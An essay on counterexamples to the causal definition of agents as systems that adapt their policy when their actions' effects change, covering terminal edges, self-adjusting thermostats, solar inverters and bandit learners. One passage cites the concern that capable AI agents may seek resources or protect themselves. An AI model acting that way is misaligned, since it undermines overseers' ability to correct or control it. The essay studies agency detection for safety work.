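# Counterexamples to defining agents as systems that adapt their policy when their actions have different effects

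## What the definition says and how it is tested

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is usually understood as something that acts in pursuit of a goal. People, firms and animals are the usual examples, while stones are not agents. People disagree about thermostats, markets and trained software. This disagreement matters for AI safety research, where analysts draw diagrams that label some variables as a system's decisions and others as its goals, then use the labels to work out what the system has an incentive to do. Often the modeller simply assumes these labels. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) set out to replace that assumption with an experiment, which required a definition of agency that an experiment could check.

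Under this definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This report calls this the adaptation criterion. A policy, or decision rule, maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a driver whose policy is to brake at red lights changes that policy by braking earlier after learning that the brakes are worn.

The criterion is motivated by the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water more, so someone who looked only at results might take the rock for a very good flow-reducer, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues take from the philosopher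 Daniel Dennett the idea that an agent's outputs are moved by reasons, and they treat the firm's readiness to change its price as evidence that profit was its reason for the original price. They contrast this with an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and others, on which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by citing an objective. That proposal considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

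Readers can easily miss the condition that the firm finds out its actions have different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition, which describes systems that would adapt if they "were aware" of the difference. The one-sentence version from 2022 omits awareness, so the formal framework has to add it.

### The mouse on ice

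That apparatus consists of causal graphs, in which every variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and then observing which other variables change.

The running example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. This choice is the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position, $X$, matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise the mouse slides to the opposite side. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is $D \to X \to U$.

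A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance is therefore

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$. The value for right minus the value for left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. Right is therefore better if $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it, left is better if they fall on opposite sides, and the two are equally good if either equals one half.

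| Ice ($p$) | Cheese ($q$) | Chance of cheese, going right | Going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the second row, the ice has become more slippery and the mouse's prospects are worse, yet a perfectly rational mouse does what it did before. A system fails the criterion only if no change of the relevant kind would make it adapt its policy, so ignoring one particular change is not enough to fail.

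The numbers $p$ and $q$ describe how the mouse's world works, and the graph $D \to X \to U$ doesn't include them. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second layer. The variables $D$, $X$ and $U$ are object-level variables, meaning quantities in the situation itself, such as a move, a position or a reward. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that describes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the iciness of the floor, $\tilde U$ is the distribution of the cheese, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy, since the mechanism of a decision is the rule for making it. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ means that a change in where the cheese tends to lie changes how the mouse chooses.

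Much causal modelling forbids arrows from one mechanism to another, because modellers commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. According to Kenton and colleagues, the assumption fails for agents.

The two layers allow two kinds of experiment. A mechanism intervention changes how the world works and gives the system the chance to respond. An object-level intervention changes one outcome after the policy is already in place. The distinction comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which calls the two kinds pre-policy and post-policy interventions. The mouse example is simplest with many rounds. Making the floor slipperier in every round is a mechanism intervention if the mouse can learn from earlier rounds.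 The experimenter finds the new policy by watching the mouse after its learning has settled (strictly, by watching forever). Shoving the mouse leftwards once at that point is an object-level intervention, and the mouse's failure to plan for the shove tells us nothing about whether it is an agent.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* derives the upper layer from repetition of this kind. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward each time, and its second choice depends partly on its first reward. Dropping the first round from the graph turns the path through that round's reward into a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. The arrow represents ordinary learning from the earlier reward, although it may seem to run backwards in time, from consequence to choice.

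### Terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues identify a system's goals by looking for terminal edges. A terminal edge is a link showing that a policy responds to a variable's mechanism for that variable's own sake, and only because the action has effects. The first condition is needed because an arrow into a policy isn't enough to show what the system's goal is. The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but nobody supposes that the mouse cares about ice. The second condition is needed because one mechanism may respond to another for reasons unrelated to its own effects, so an arrow between mechanisms isn't enough to show that the system has a goal at all.

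The test works by cutting variables loose. A structural mechanism intervention gives a variable $V$ a new mechanism $\tilde v$ under which it ignores its object-level causes, or "parents":

$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

Because this is a change of mechanism, an agent in the system has a chance to learn of it. Let $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ be a mechanism arrow, and let $\tilde z$ be a setting of all the mechanisms except $\tilde W$ and $\tilde V$. The arrow is terminal if it meets two conditions.

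1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the direct effects ("children") of $W$ have stopped depending on $W$. In symbols, there is some $\tilde z$ that makes every child of $W$ ignore its parents, and some pair $\tilde w, \tilde w'$, such that
$$P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde z, \tilde w)) \neq P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde z, \tilde w')).$$

2. $\tilde V$ does not respond to $\tilde W$ after the children of $V$ have stopped depending on $V$. In symbols, for every $\tilde z$ that makes every child of $V$ ignore its parents, and every pair $\tilde w, \tilde w'$,
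$$P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde z, \tilde w)) = P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde z, \tilde w')).$$
If $W$ is itself a child of $V$, then $\tilde w$ and $\tilde w'$ must also be settings under which $W$ ignores $V$.

The cheese meets both conditions. $U$ has no children, so the first condition requires no cutting, and moving $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 flips the mouse's choice. For the second, suppose the ice carries the mouse to the right with some fixed probability $r$ whatever it chooses. Its chance of cheese is then $rq + (1-r)(1-q)$, which does not depend on its choice, so it has no reason to choose differently as $q$ varies. So $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is terminal. The ice fails the first condition. If the mouse's chance of receiving cheese does not depend on where it ends up, changes in $p$ no longer matter to it and the response to $\tilde X$ disappears, because the mouse wanted to be on the right only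 for the cheese.

A variation on the rock example shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose the rock is soft, so that running water wears it down, and the pipe is replaced by a wider one through which the water runs more slowly. The rock now erodes less. Its eventual size has responded to a change in how its size affects the flow, so on a loose reading of the one-sentence definition the rock has adapted. It also meets the first condition if the model contains nothing downstream of the flow. Now suppose the experimenter controls the flow with a pump, so that the rock's size has no effect on it. Fast water still wears the rock down more than slow water does. Because this response remains when the rock has no influence on the flow, the second condition is not met, so the edge is not terminal and the rock is not an agent. Readers who know the work only from DeepMind's plain-language summary,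 *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), could miss this, because the summary explains terminal edges by the first condition alone.

Two algorithms carry out the test. The first builds the two-layer graph from interventional data. For each pair of variables, it holds everything else fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the other responds in at least one setting. It then applies the two conditions to each arrow between mechanisms. The second algorithm uses the resulting graph to classify the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, a utility if one runs out of it, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, the procedure correctly identifies $D$ as a decision,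 $U$ as a utility and $X$ as a chance variable.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer in general, provided that five assumptions hold. In plain words:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and at least one thing it values, its decisions can affect what it values, and the whole forms a single connected cluster that belongs to no other agent.
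2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent responds with a policy that maximises its expected utility, in every situation in which it might have to choose. This takes for granted that the agent knows about the interventions.
3. An agent that finds several policies equally good picks among them in a fixed order, so that it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms.
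5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents by any deterministic rule whatever.

The theorem then states that if a game satisfies all five assumptions, running the two algorithms on it produces the game's graph. The theorem starts from a game whose players, decisions and utilities are already specified, and whose players already choose optimally. It guarantees that the experiments recover these players, but it does not show that whatever the experiments pick out elsewhere should be called an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also read the result narrowly, as a set of assumptions under which one can identify the variables that belong to best-responding agents.

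To be right about agents, the procedure must find every decision and must not label anything else a decision. The proof that it finds every decision constructs interventions that force an optimal agent to change its policy. The proof that it labels nothing else a decision only appeals to assumption 4. Kenton and colleagues present that assumption as a weak form of the usual independence of mechanisms, and it is harmless for pipes and ice. But anything that adapts in the terminal way without being an agent violates the assumption, so a defender of the definition cannot cite the theorem as evidence that no such thing exists.

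Kenton and colleagues discuss two breaches of assumption 1 themselves. In the first, a human and a robot share a single utility, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, so it detects agency but gets the number of agents wrong. In the second, more serious breach, Red makes a choice that affects only Blue's utility, and Blue makes a choice that affects Red's. Because the procedure holds Blue's policy fixed, Red's choice makes no difference to Red's own utility. Red therefore has no reason to respond when that utility changes, and the procedure labels Red's decision as chance. Yet Red does have some influence over its own utility, because Blue's policy responds to Red's, and a system shrewd enough to exploit this would look like an agent to most people. Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude such strategic behavior, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

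Neither case refutes the theorem, which applies only to games that meet its conditions. But the definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy does not mention connected clusters, optimal play or fixed tie-breaking, and its examples are mice, firms and human beings, none of which satisfies assumption 2. A defender could avoid counterexamples by narrowing the definition to what the theorem covers. It would then define only ideal players in well-behaved games, and nobody could use it to decide whether a given piece of software or a given firm is an agent. If the definition is meant to settle such questions, a case that breaks an assumption can still count against it.

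Kenton and colleagues concede part of this. Before stating the five assumptions, they give a looser set of conditions under which the procedure will find any given decision. The model must include either the utility in question or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Interventions that change which policy is best must also be available, and the experimenter must carry them out in a way that lets the policy respond. They warn that the procedure may also generate false positives under these conditions. Outside the idealised setting, they therefore come closer to claiming that agents adapt than that everything that adapts is an agent.

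Their later wording is also more cautious. The 2022 abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The 2023 journal abstract, reproduced in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describes an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In a further restatement, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that when one mechanism adapts to another, the first "may" belong to a decision and the second to a utility. They claim necessary and sufficient criteria only for ideal game-theoretic players. The journal abstract keeps the one-sentence definition from 2022 unchanged, including the word "roughly".

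### Two kinds of counterexample

A definition of this form can face two kinds of counterexample, both harder to construct than they look. A false positive meets the adaptation criterion but does not seem to be an agent, which counts against the claim that adapting is sufficient for agency. A false negative seems to be an agent but does not meet the criterion, which counts against the claim that adapting is necessary.

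The verdict depends partly on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that a workshop builds from it, and the correctness of the thermometer's readings. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility, because the designer now appears to be aiming at a particular kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable and consistent with each other. *Discovering Agents* advises choosing variables that one knows how to measure and set, including mechanisms, but gives no procedure for choosing them.

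The boundary of the system matters as much as the list of variables. A thermostat fails the test on its own but passes if its designers are counted as part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses the same device to argue that any judgement of agency is relative to a choice of boundary and goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept the odd-sounding consequence that a man whose garden sprinkler has broken has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk round the garden. So someone who offers a counterexample has to state the variables and the boundary, and then keep to them. The common-sense view that the man is an agent in a larger model is no objection to the criterion's result in the small one.

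To show a failure to adapt, an experiment must also intervene on a mechanism in a way that gives the system good reason to change its policy. A mouse that still walks right after a single unannounced change to the ice doesn't meet this standard, because the intervention was object-level. A mouse that still walks right when $p$ drops from 0.75 to 0.6 doesn't either, because right is still its best move. A false negative requires a system that keeps the same policy under every mechanism intervention in the model, including ones that would give it good reason to change. A false positive requires a response that passes both conditions for a terminal edge, which the eroding rock fails to do even though it satisfies the slogan.

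Finally, a counterexample needs a reason, independent of the criterion, for saying that the thing is or is not an agent. Showing that its behaviour maximises something is not enough. As Jørgensen and colleagues observe, every variable in every model is a best-responding agent for a constant utility function, because such a function assigns the same value to all outcomes and so no behaviour could do better. By that standard a rock would be an agent that fails to adapt, and every pipe would be a false negative for the criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, but this already requires a kind of adaptation. It is better to use the reasons people already rely on, such as that a thing has beliefs or aims, that it plans, or that it chose its course for a reason, and to deny that it is an agent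 when a complete account of it mentions none of these. These reasons are less exact than the test, and a defender of the definition can always reply that we should give up the intuition instead.

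## Thermostats and self-adjusting controllers

A thermostat set to 20 degrees may switch a heater on and off dozens of times a day. Its output changes with each switch, but its policy, "on when the reading is below 20, off otherwise", stays the same, and the adaptation criterion concerns only the policy. To see whether the policy can change, Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps following its old rule. If the room is at 19 degrees, it turns the unit on, and because the reading stays below 20, the unit runs until it can cool the room no further. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this criterion. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater.

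The rewired thermostat fails badly, but reversing its action would make it work. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, simulated two controllers that had to match an unpredictable binary signal using a sensor, a memory and an actuator with error rates of 10, 5 and 10 per cent respectively. The controllers differed in one policy bit, which made one of them invert its action. The corrective controller succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the inverting one 21.2 per cent, although every measure of the information passing through them was identical. The experimenters fixed the bit in both controllers. A controller that sets the bit itself is a harder case for the adaptation criterion.

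### A controller with one bit of memory

Suppose an engineer adds a start-up routine to the thermostat. The routine runs the unit for ten minutes and checks whether the room has warmed or cooled. If the room has warmed, the thermostat stores a 1 and adopts the rule "on below 20". If the room has cooled, it stores a 0 and adopts "on above 20". The routine repeats every morning, so if someone rewires the heater overnight to make it cool the room, the thermostat reverses its policy the next time the routine runs.

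The formal test is harder for a self-adjusting controller to pass than the informal definition, so the controller is a less obvious false positive than it looks. Let $R$ be the temperature at the start of some period, $D$ whether the unit is on, and $T$ the temperature at the end. The arrows are $R \to D$, $R \to T$ and $D \to T$. The mechanism $\tilde T$ includes whether the unit heats or cools, and $\tilde D$ is the controller's rule. The morning probe plays the same role as the earlier rounds in the mouse example.

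The edge $\tilde T \to \tilde D$ must meet two conditions to be terminal. Since $T$ has no children to disconnect, the first holds if reversing the unit reverses the rule. The second requires the rule to stop responding to $\tilde T$ once the unit has no effect on the temperature, and the controller violates it. Suppose the building's central plant brings the room from 20 degrees to 23 in one setting of $\tilde T$ and to 17 in another, whatever the unit does. The controller runs its probe, finds a warmer room in one setting and a cooler room in the other, and stores different bits. Its rule has responded to $\tilde T$ although its switching made no difference, so the edge is not terminal, and the controller fails to be an agent for the same reason as the eroding rock.

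The controller can avoid this problem by running two trials from the same starting temperature, one with the unit off and one with it on, and storing the sign of the difference between the final temperatures. When the central plant is in charge, both trials end at 23 degrees, or both at 17, so the difference is zero. The controller then needs a fixed fallback, such as the factory rule "on below 20". If it chose its fallback by looking at the temperature, the edge would again fail to be terminal. Kenton and colleagues similarly require their ideal agents to break ties in a fixed order. Reusing the sign stored the day before is also risky, because the rule would then depend on the order of the experiments unless the experimenter cleared the memory between them.

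With the fixed fallback, the controller passes both conditions, at least in a room without draughts. Draughts can make the two trials differ even when the unit is dead. Ignoring differences of less than half a degree helps, but the distribution over policies must be exactly the same in every setting where the unit has no effect, and the controller will wrongly detect an effect more often in a very draughty room than in a calm one. Averaging over many mornings removes the error in the limit, and Kenton and colleagues take their measurements in that limit. People who see patterns in coincidences would also fail the requirement of identical distributions.

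Whether the controller changes its policy depends on what the model counts as an observation. If the probe's result counts as one, the controller follows the same rule before and after the rewiring, mapping a probe result and a temperature to "on" or "off", and the procedure finds no decision. The mouse can be redescribed in the same way, because its memories of earlier rounds could count as observations and its way of learning as one fixed rule. Ruling out the controller on these grounds would therefore rule out most learners too.

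### Temperature, comfort and the sensor

In the three-variable model, $T$ gets the label "utility", perhaps only because the model leaves out what the heating is for. The thermometer got that label for the same reason in the model that omitted correctness. We can therefore add a variable $C$ for the occupant's comfort, with an arrow $T \to C$.

If a new occupant prefers 17 degrees, $\tilde C$ changes but the controller's rule does not. If the occupant feels equally comfortable at any temperature, $C$ no longer depends on $T$, but reversing the unit still reverses the rule. So $T$ remains the utility and $C$ is a chance variable. By contrast, someone who worked the unit by hand for her own comfort would change her rule if her comfort came to depend on temperature differently. If temperature no longer affected her comfort, she would have no reason to respond to the unit being reversed.

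Adding the controller's sensor changes the result again. Let $M$ be the later reading, with an arrow $T \to M$. If the sensor sticks, so that $M$ no longer depends on $T$, both trials give the same reading. The controller then uses its fallback whether the unit heats or cools, so it no longer responds to $\tilde T$. Reversing the sensor's scale reverses the rule. In this finer model, the reading is the utility and the temperature is only a means to it. The controller counts as an agent in both models, so the counterexample holds whichever model describes its goal better.

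### Two engineered relatives

Engineers have built controllers of this general kind for decades. One problem they faced was control with an unknown gain sign, where nobody knows in advance whether pushing harder will move the controlled quantity up or down. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed how a smooth controller could cope. Let $x$ be the distance from the target and $u$ the control, with $\dot x = ax + bu$, where $a$ and $b$ are unknown and $b$ is not zero. The controller follows

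$$u = N(k)\,x, \qquad \dot k = x^2, \qquad N(k) = k^2\cos k.$$

While an error persists, $k$ grows, and $N(k)$ swings between larger and larger positive and negative values. The controller pushes one way and then, if the error remains, harder the other way. To see why this ends, multiply the equation for $\dot x$ by $x$, replace $x^2$ with $\dot k$, and integrate from $k = 0$:

$$\tfrac12 x^2 = \tfrac12 x_0^2 + ak + b\int_0^k N(s)\,ds.$$

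The integral oscillates roughly like $k^2 \sin k$. If $k$ grew forever, the right-hand side would eventually become negative, whatever the sign of $b$. The left-hand side can't be negative, so $k$ must level off, which requires the error to decay to zero.

If $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and the error starts at 1, the error climbs to about 2.3 before falling to zero, and $k$ settles near 2.8, where $N$ is negative. If $b = -1$ instead, the controller first pushes the right way, but too weakly to stop the error growing, and then pushes much harder the wrong way. The error reaches about 7.1 before it falls, and $k$ settles near 6.1, where $N$ is positive. Reversing the effect of the controller's action therefore reverses the rule it settles on, as the one-sentence definition requires.

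Yet Nussbaum's controller fails the formal test. Suppose $u$ is disconnected from $x$, and $x$ is held at 0 in one setting and at 1 in another. Then $k$ stays constant in the first setting but grows without limit in the second, so the rule keeps changing there even though the control has no effect. The controller responds to how long an error lasts and never compares what happens with its control input to what would have happened without it.

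Extremum seeking comes closer to making that comparison. An extremum-seeking controller looks for the peak of an unknown curve by making small moves and watching the result. Solar inverters commonly use it, because a panel gives the most power at one particular voltage, and that voltage shifts with heat and light. A common rule moves the voltage $v$ in steps of size $\delta$ and monitors the power $P$:

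$$v_{n+1} = v_n + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big[(P_n - P_{n-1})(v_n - v_{n-1})\big].$$

In words, if the last step raised the power, take another in the same direction, and otherwise turn back.

Suppose a panel yields $300 - 2(v-32)^2$ watts at $v$ volts, and the inverter has found the peak at 32 volts. The panel then heats up, and the curve becomes $280 - 2(v-28)^2$. At 32 volts the panel now gives only 248 watts. The inverter moves in one-volt steps, so it next tries 31 volts and gets 262 watts. That is less than the 300 it recorded before the panel heated up, so it wrongly turns back. At 32 volts it gets 248 watts, turns again, and steps down through 31, 30 and 29 to 28 volts, where it gets 280 watts, about 13 per cent more than at 32 volts. It then hovers between 27 and 29 volts.

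The inverter took the wrong turn because its rule treats every change in power as a result of its own last step. If voltage has no effect on power and power stays constant, the rule keeps the voltage fixed at any level of power, as a terminal edge requires. If voltage has no effect but power varies with passing clouds, the voltage wanders. The policy therefore differs between steady and cloudy skies, even though voltage affects nothing in either case, so on a strict reading the inverter also fails the test.

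Engineers can reduce the error by adding a small, regular wobble to the setting and responding only to the part of the output that is correlated with it. If the setting is $\hat\theta + \alpha\sin\omega t$ and the output is $J$, the rule $\dot{\hat\theta} = \kappa J \sin\omega t$ moves $\hat\theta$ toward higher output at an average rate of about $\tfrac12\kappa\alpha J'(\hat\theta)$. When the setting has no effect on a steady output, the average rate is zero. Clouds still disturb the setting, though less if $\kappa$ is small. So whether a solar inverter counts as an agent under a literal reading of the test depends on the weather that the experimenter includes.

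### From "it adapts" to "it is an agent"

The repaired one-bit controller, in a quiet room, gives the cleanest version of the objection:

1. The controller changes its policy when its switching has a different effect on the room.
2. The change passes both conditions for a terminal edge.
3. Anything whose policy responds in that way is an agent.
4. So the controller is an agent.
5. But a complete account of the controller mentions two trials, a subtraction and a stored bit, and no belief, aim or plan. So it is not an agent.

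Draughts cast doubt on the second step for real devices, but a definition also has to work for imaginary cases, and Kenton and colleagues recommend running their test as a thought experiment. Only the third and fifth steps therefore remain in doubt.

A defender can reject the fifth and accept that there are minimal agents. Kenton and colleagues come close to this. The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects goal-directed systems to have traits including self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility, and Kenton and colleagues say that such systems are agentic in a much stronger sense than theirs. They use adaptation to test for goal-directed influence, separating what a system systematically brings about from its side effects. By that standard the controller's influence on temperature is goal-directed, and calling it an agent means only that.

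The reply is consistent, and it works for labelling diagrams. Someone who labels the switching a decision and the temperature a utility will correctly predict what the controller does after a rewiring. The reply is less helpful for deciding which systems to worry about. Kenton and colleagues begin from the concern that capable agents may seek resources or protect themselves as a means to almost any goal, and the fact that a controller runs two trials and subtracts the results is no reason to expect it to do either. If such minimal systems count as agents, identifying a system as an agent gives little warning of these behaviours.

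A defender could instead amend the third step to say that one bit of adaptation isn't enough. But the mouse's adaptation is also one bit, since it goes either left or right under every setting of the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues even claim that their definition has an advantage over the proposal by Orseau and others because it can handle a system with a single two-way decision. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much anyway. A solar inverter chooses among many voltages, yet it seems no more like an agent than a controller that chooses between two rules does. If the controller lacks something, it is probably something other than options, perhaps an inner model of the room. Or it may simply have very little agency. Requiring one fixed goal doesn't obviously exclude the controller, since it steers towards 20 degrees under both wirings.

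### The earlier dispute over feedback and purpose

Philosophers and scientists argued over similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable in science by tying it to feedback. The paper grew out of a wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*) and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

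Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They take a goal to be a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock doesn't, because the clock's movement tends towards no particular final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the object corrects its course according to its remaining distance from the goal.

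This standard is easier to meet than the adaptation criterion. An ordinary thermostat meets it as long as the heater heats. The torpedo meets it too, but if someone reversed its rudder and its steering rule stayed fixed, it would turn away from its target, so Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent on its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots its target by more with every correction, and compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. They treat this as a failure of control and don't ask whether the machine would change its rule in response, which is what distinguishes the one-bit controller from the thermostat.

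The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He argued that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. He also objected that "correlation" was undefined, and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a clockwork toy that runs into a wall and stops has reached a goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly assuming a human one, and he tied purpose to desire and belief instead. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed both papers with Taylor's rejoinder.

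Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, added two difficulties in 1959. First, purposeful behaviour may have a goal that doesn't exist. When someone gropes in the dark for matches that aren't there, no signal from the matches can be guiding his hand. Second, the same behaviour may fit several goals, so observers can't tell from the movements alone which one it is for.

The adaptation criterion handles both of Scheffler's points better. The man would search elsewhere if he learned that matches usually lay elsewhere, and this can be true even if there are none in the room tonight. When behaviour fits two goals, an experimenter can separate them and see which one the policy still responds to. The criterion also excludes the clockwork toy, which runs the same way wherever the wall is and whatever effects its running has. It can explain Bedau's contrast, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*,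 between a woodpecker hunting for grubs and a pendulum returning to rest. The woodpecker would hunt differently if pecking stopped producing grubs, while the pendulum's motion doesn't depend on its effects.

Taylor's worry about borrowed goals is harder to answer. The test identifies temperature as the controller's goal without reference to anyone's wishes, but a person chose the variables and the target of 20 degrees. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, discusses a related criticism from mid-century continental philosophers, who held that a goal must originate in the agent it belongs to, whereas an artefact gets its purpose from its maker or user. On this view, 20 degrees is the occupant's goal and the controller has none, which supports the claim that the controller is a false positive. But an experimenter would then have to know whose goal it was before deciding whether the adaptation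 showed agency, and Kenton and colleagues designed their definition so that nobody would need to know in advance who the decision-makers are.

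## Lookup tables, trained and untrained

A lookup table lists an action, or a number that determines the action, for each situation it covers. Such tables make good test cases because few people would say a list has aims, yet a large enough list could specify almost any behaviour.

The example here is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers, or arms, that each pay one coin or nothing. The left arm pays with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.3, until someone swaps the probabilities. In the model, $D$ is the arm pulled, $U$ is the payout, and the graph is $D \to U$. The swap is a mechanism intervention on $\tilde U$.

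### One swap, three tables

The frozen table has two entries, 0.8 for the left arm and 0.3 for the right, and it pulls the arm with the higher entry. An engineer trained it on the original machine and then switched the training off. After the swap it keeps pulling left, earning 0.3 coins a pull on average when pulling right would earn 0.8. No change to the arms changes its policy, so it fails the adaptation criterion.

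Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. They consider the training process an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but not the learnt policy "in general", because it stays frozen after training. Some readers will see this as a false negative, a case where the definition wrongly excludes an agent, since people ordinarily call a trained chess program an agent and a frozen policy scores high on at least one measure of goal-directedness. The two-entry table is a weak example of a false negative, though, because it would keep pulling left even if the left arm never paid again, and we wouldn't expect that of something that pulls left to get coins.

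Now suppose that the engineer leaves the training on. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q$ of how good each action is. After each pull it moves the entry for the chosen arm part of the way towards the reward $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,].$$

The full rule also adds the estimated value of the situation the action leads to, but a bandit has no next situation. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first nine pulls after the swap might go as follows.

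| Pull | Arm | Payout | Left entry | Right entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0.640 | 0.300 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.512 | 0.300 |
| 3 | left | 1 | 0.610 | 0.300 |
| 4 | left | 0 | 0.488 | 0.300 |
| 5 | left | 0 | 0.390 | 0.300 |
| 6 | left | 0 | 0.312 | 0.300 |
| 7 | left | 0 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 0.250 | 0.440 |
| 9 | right | 1 | 0.250 | 0.552 |

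After the seventh pull, the left entry is the lower of the two, and the learner switches arms. In practice, engineers also make it pull a random arm on, say, one pull in ten, because otherwise it might never again pull an arm with a very low entry.

The Q-learner adapts, but that isn't enough to pass the formal test. The response meets the first condition for a terminal edge, because the payout has no children. Kenton and colleagues cite only this reason when they mark the edge as terminal for a bandit algorithm in their appendix. The second condition requires the policy to ignore $\tilde U$ whenever both arms pay at the same rate, whatever that rate is. If both arms always pay, the left entry climbs towards 1 while the right one lags behind, and the learner almost certainly stays on the left. If neither arm ever pays, the higher entry shrinks until it drops below the other, and the learner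 ends up alternating. As with the solar inverter, the policy differs between two settings in which the choice makes no difference, so strictly speaking the edge isn't terminal.

A repair like the thermostat's also works here. Each entry becomes the plain average of all rewards from that arm. The learner still makes occasional random pulls, but otherwise it stays on the left arm unless the right arm's average is at least 0.1 higher. In the long run, equally good arms have equal averages, so the learner stays on the left whatever their shared reward rate. If the right arm is much better, the learner switches to it.

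The third system is a table indexed by whole histories, and it needs neither training nor a long run. It plays episodes of ten pulls and starts afresh after each one. One pull can turn out in four ways (left or right, paid or not), so the number of histories after which the table may have to choose is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^9 = \frac{4^{10}-1}{3} = 349{,}525.$$

The table has one entry for each history. Suppose someone fills it in so that the first eight pulls alternate between the arms, the ninth goes to whichever arm has paid more often (with a coin toss if they are level), and the tenth repeats the ninth. The table fits in a file of under 100 kilobytes. Only 1,163 of the histories can occur unless someone forces the choice of arm.

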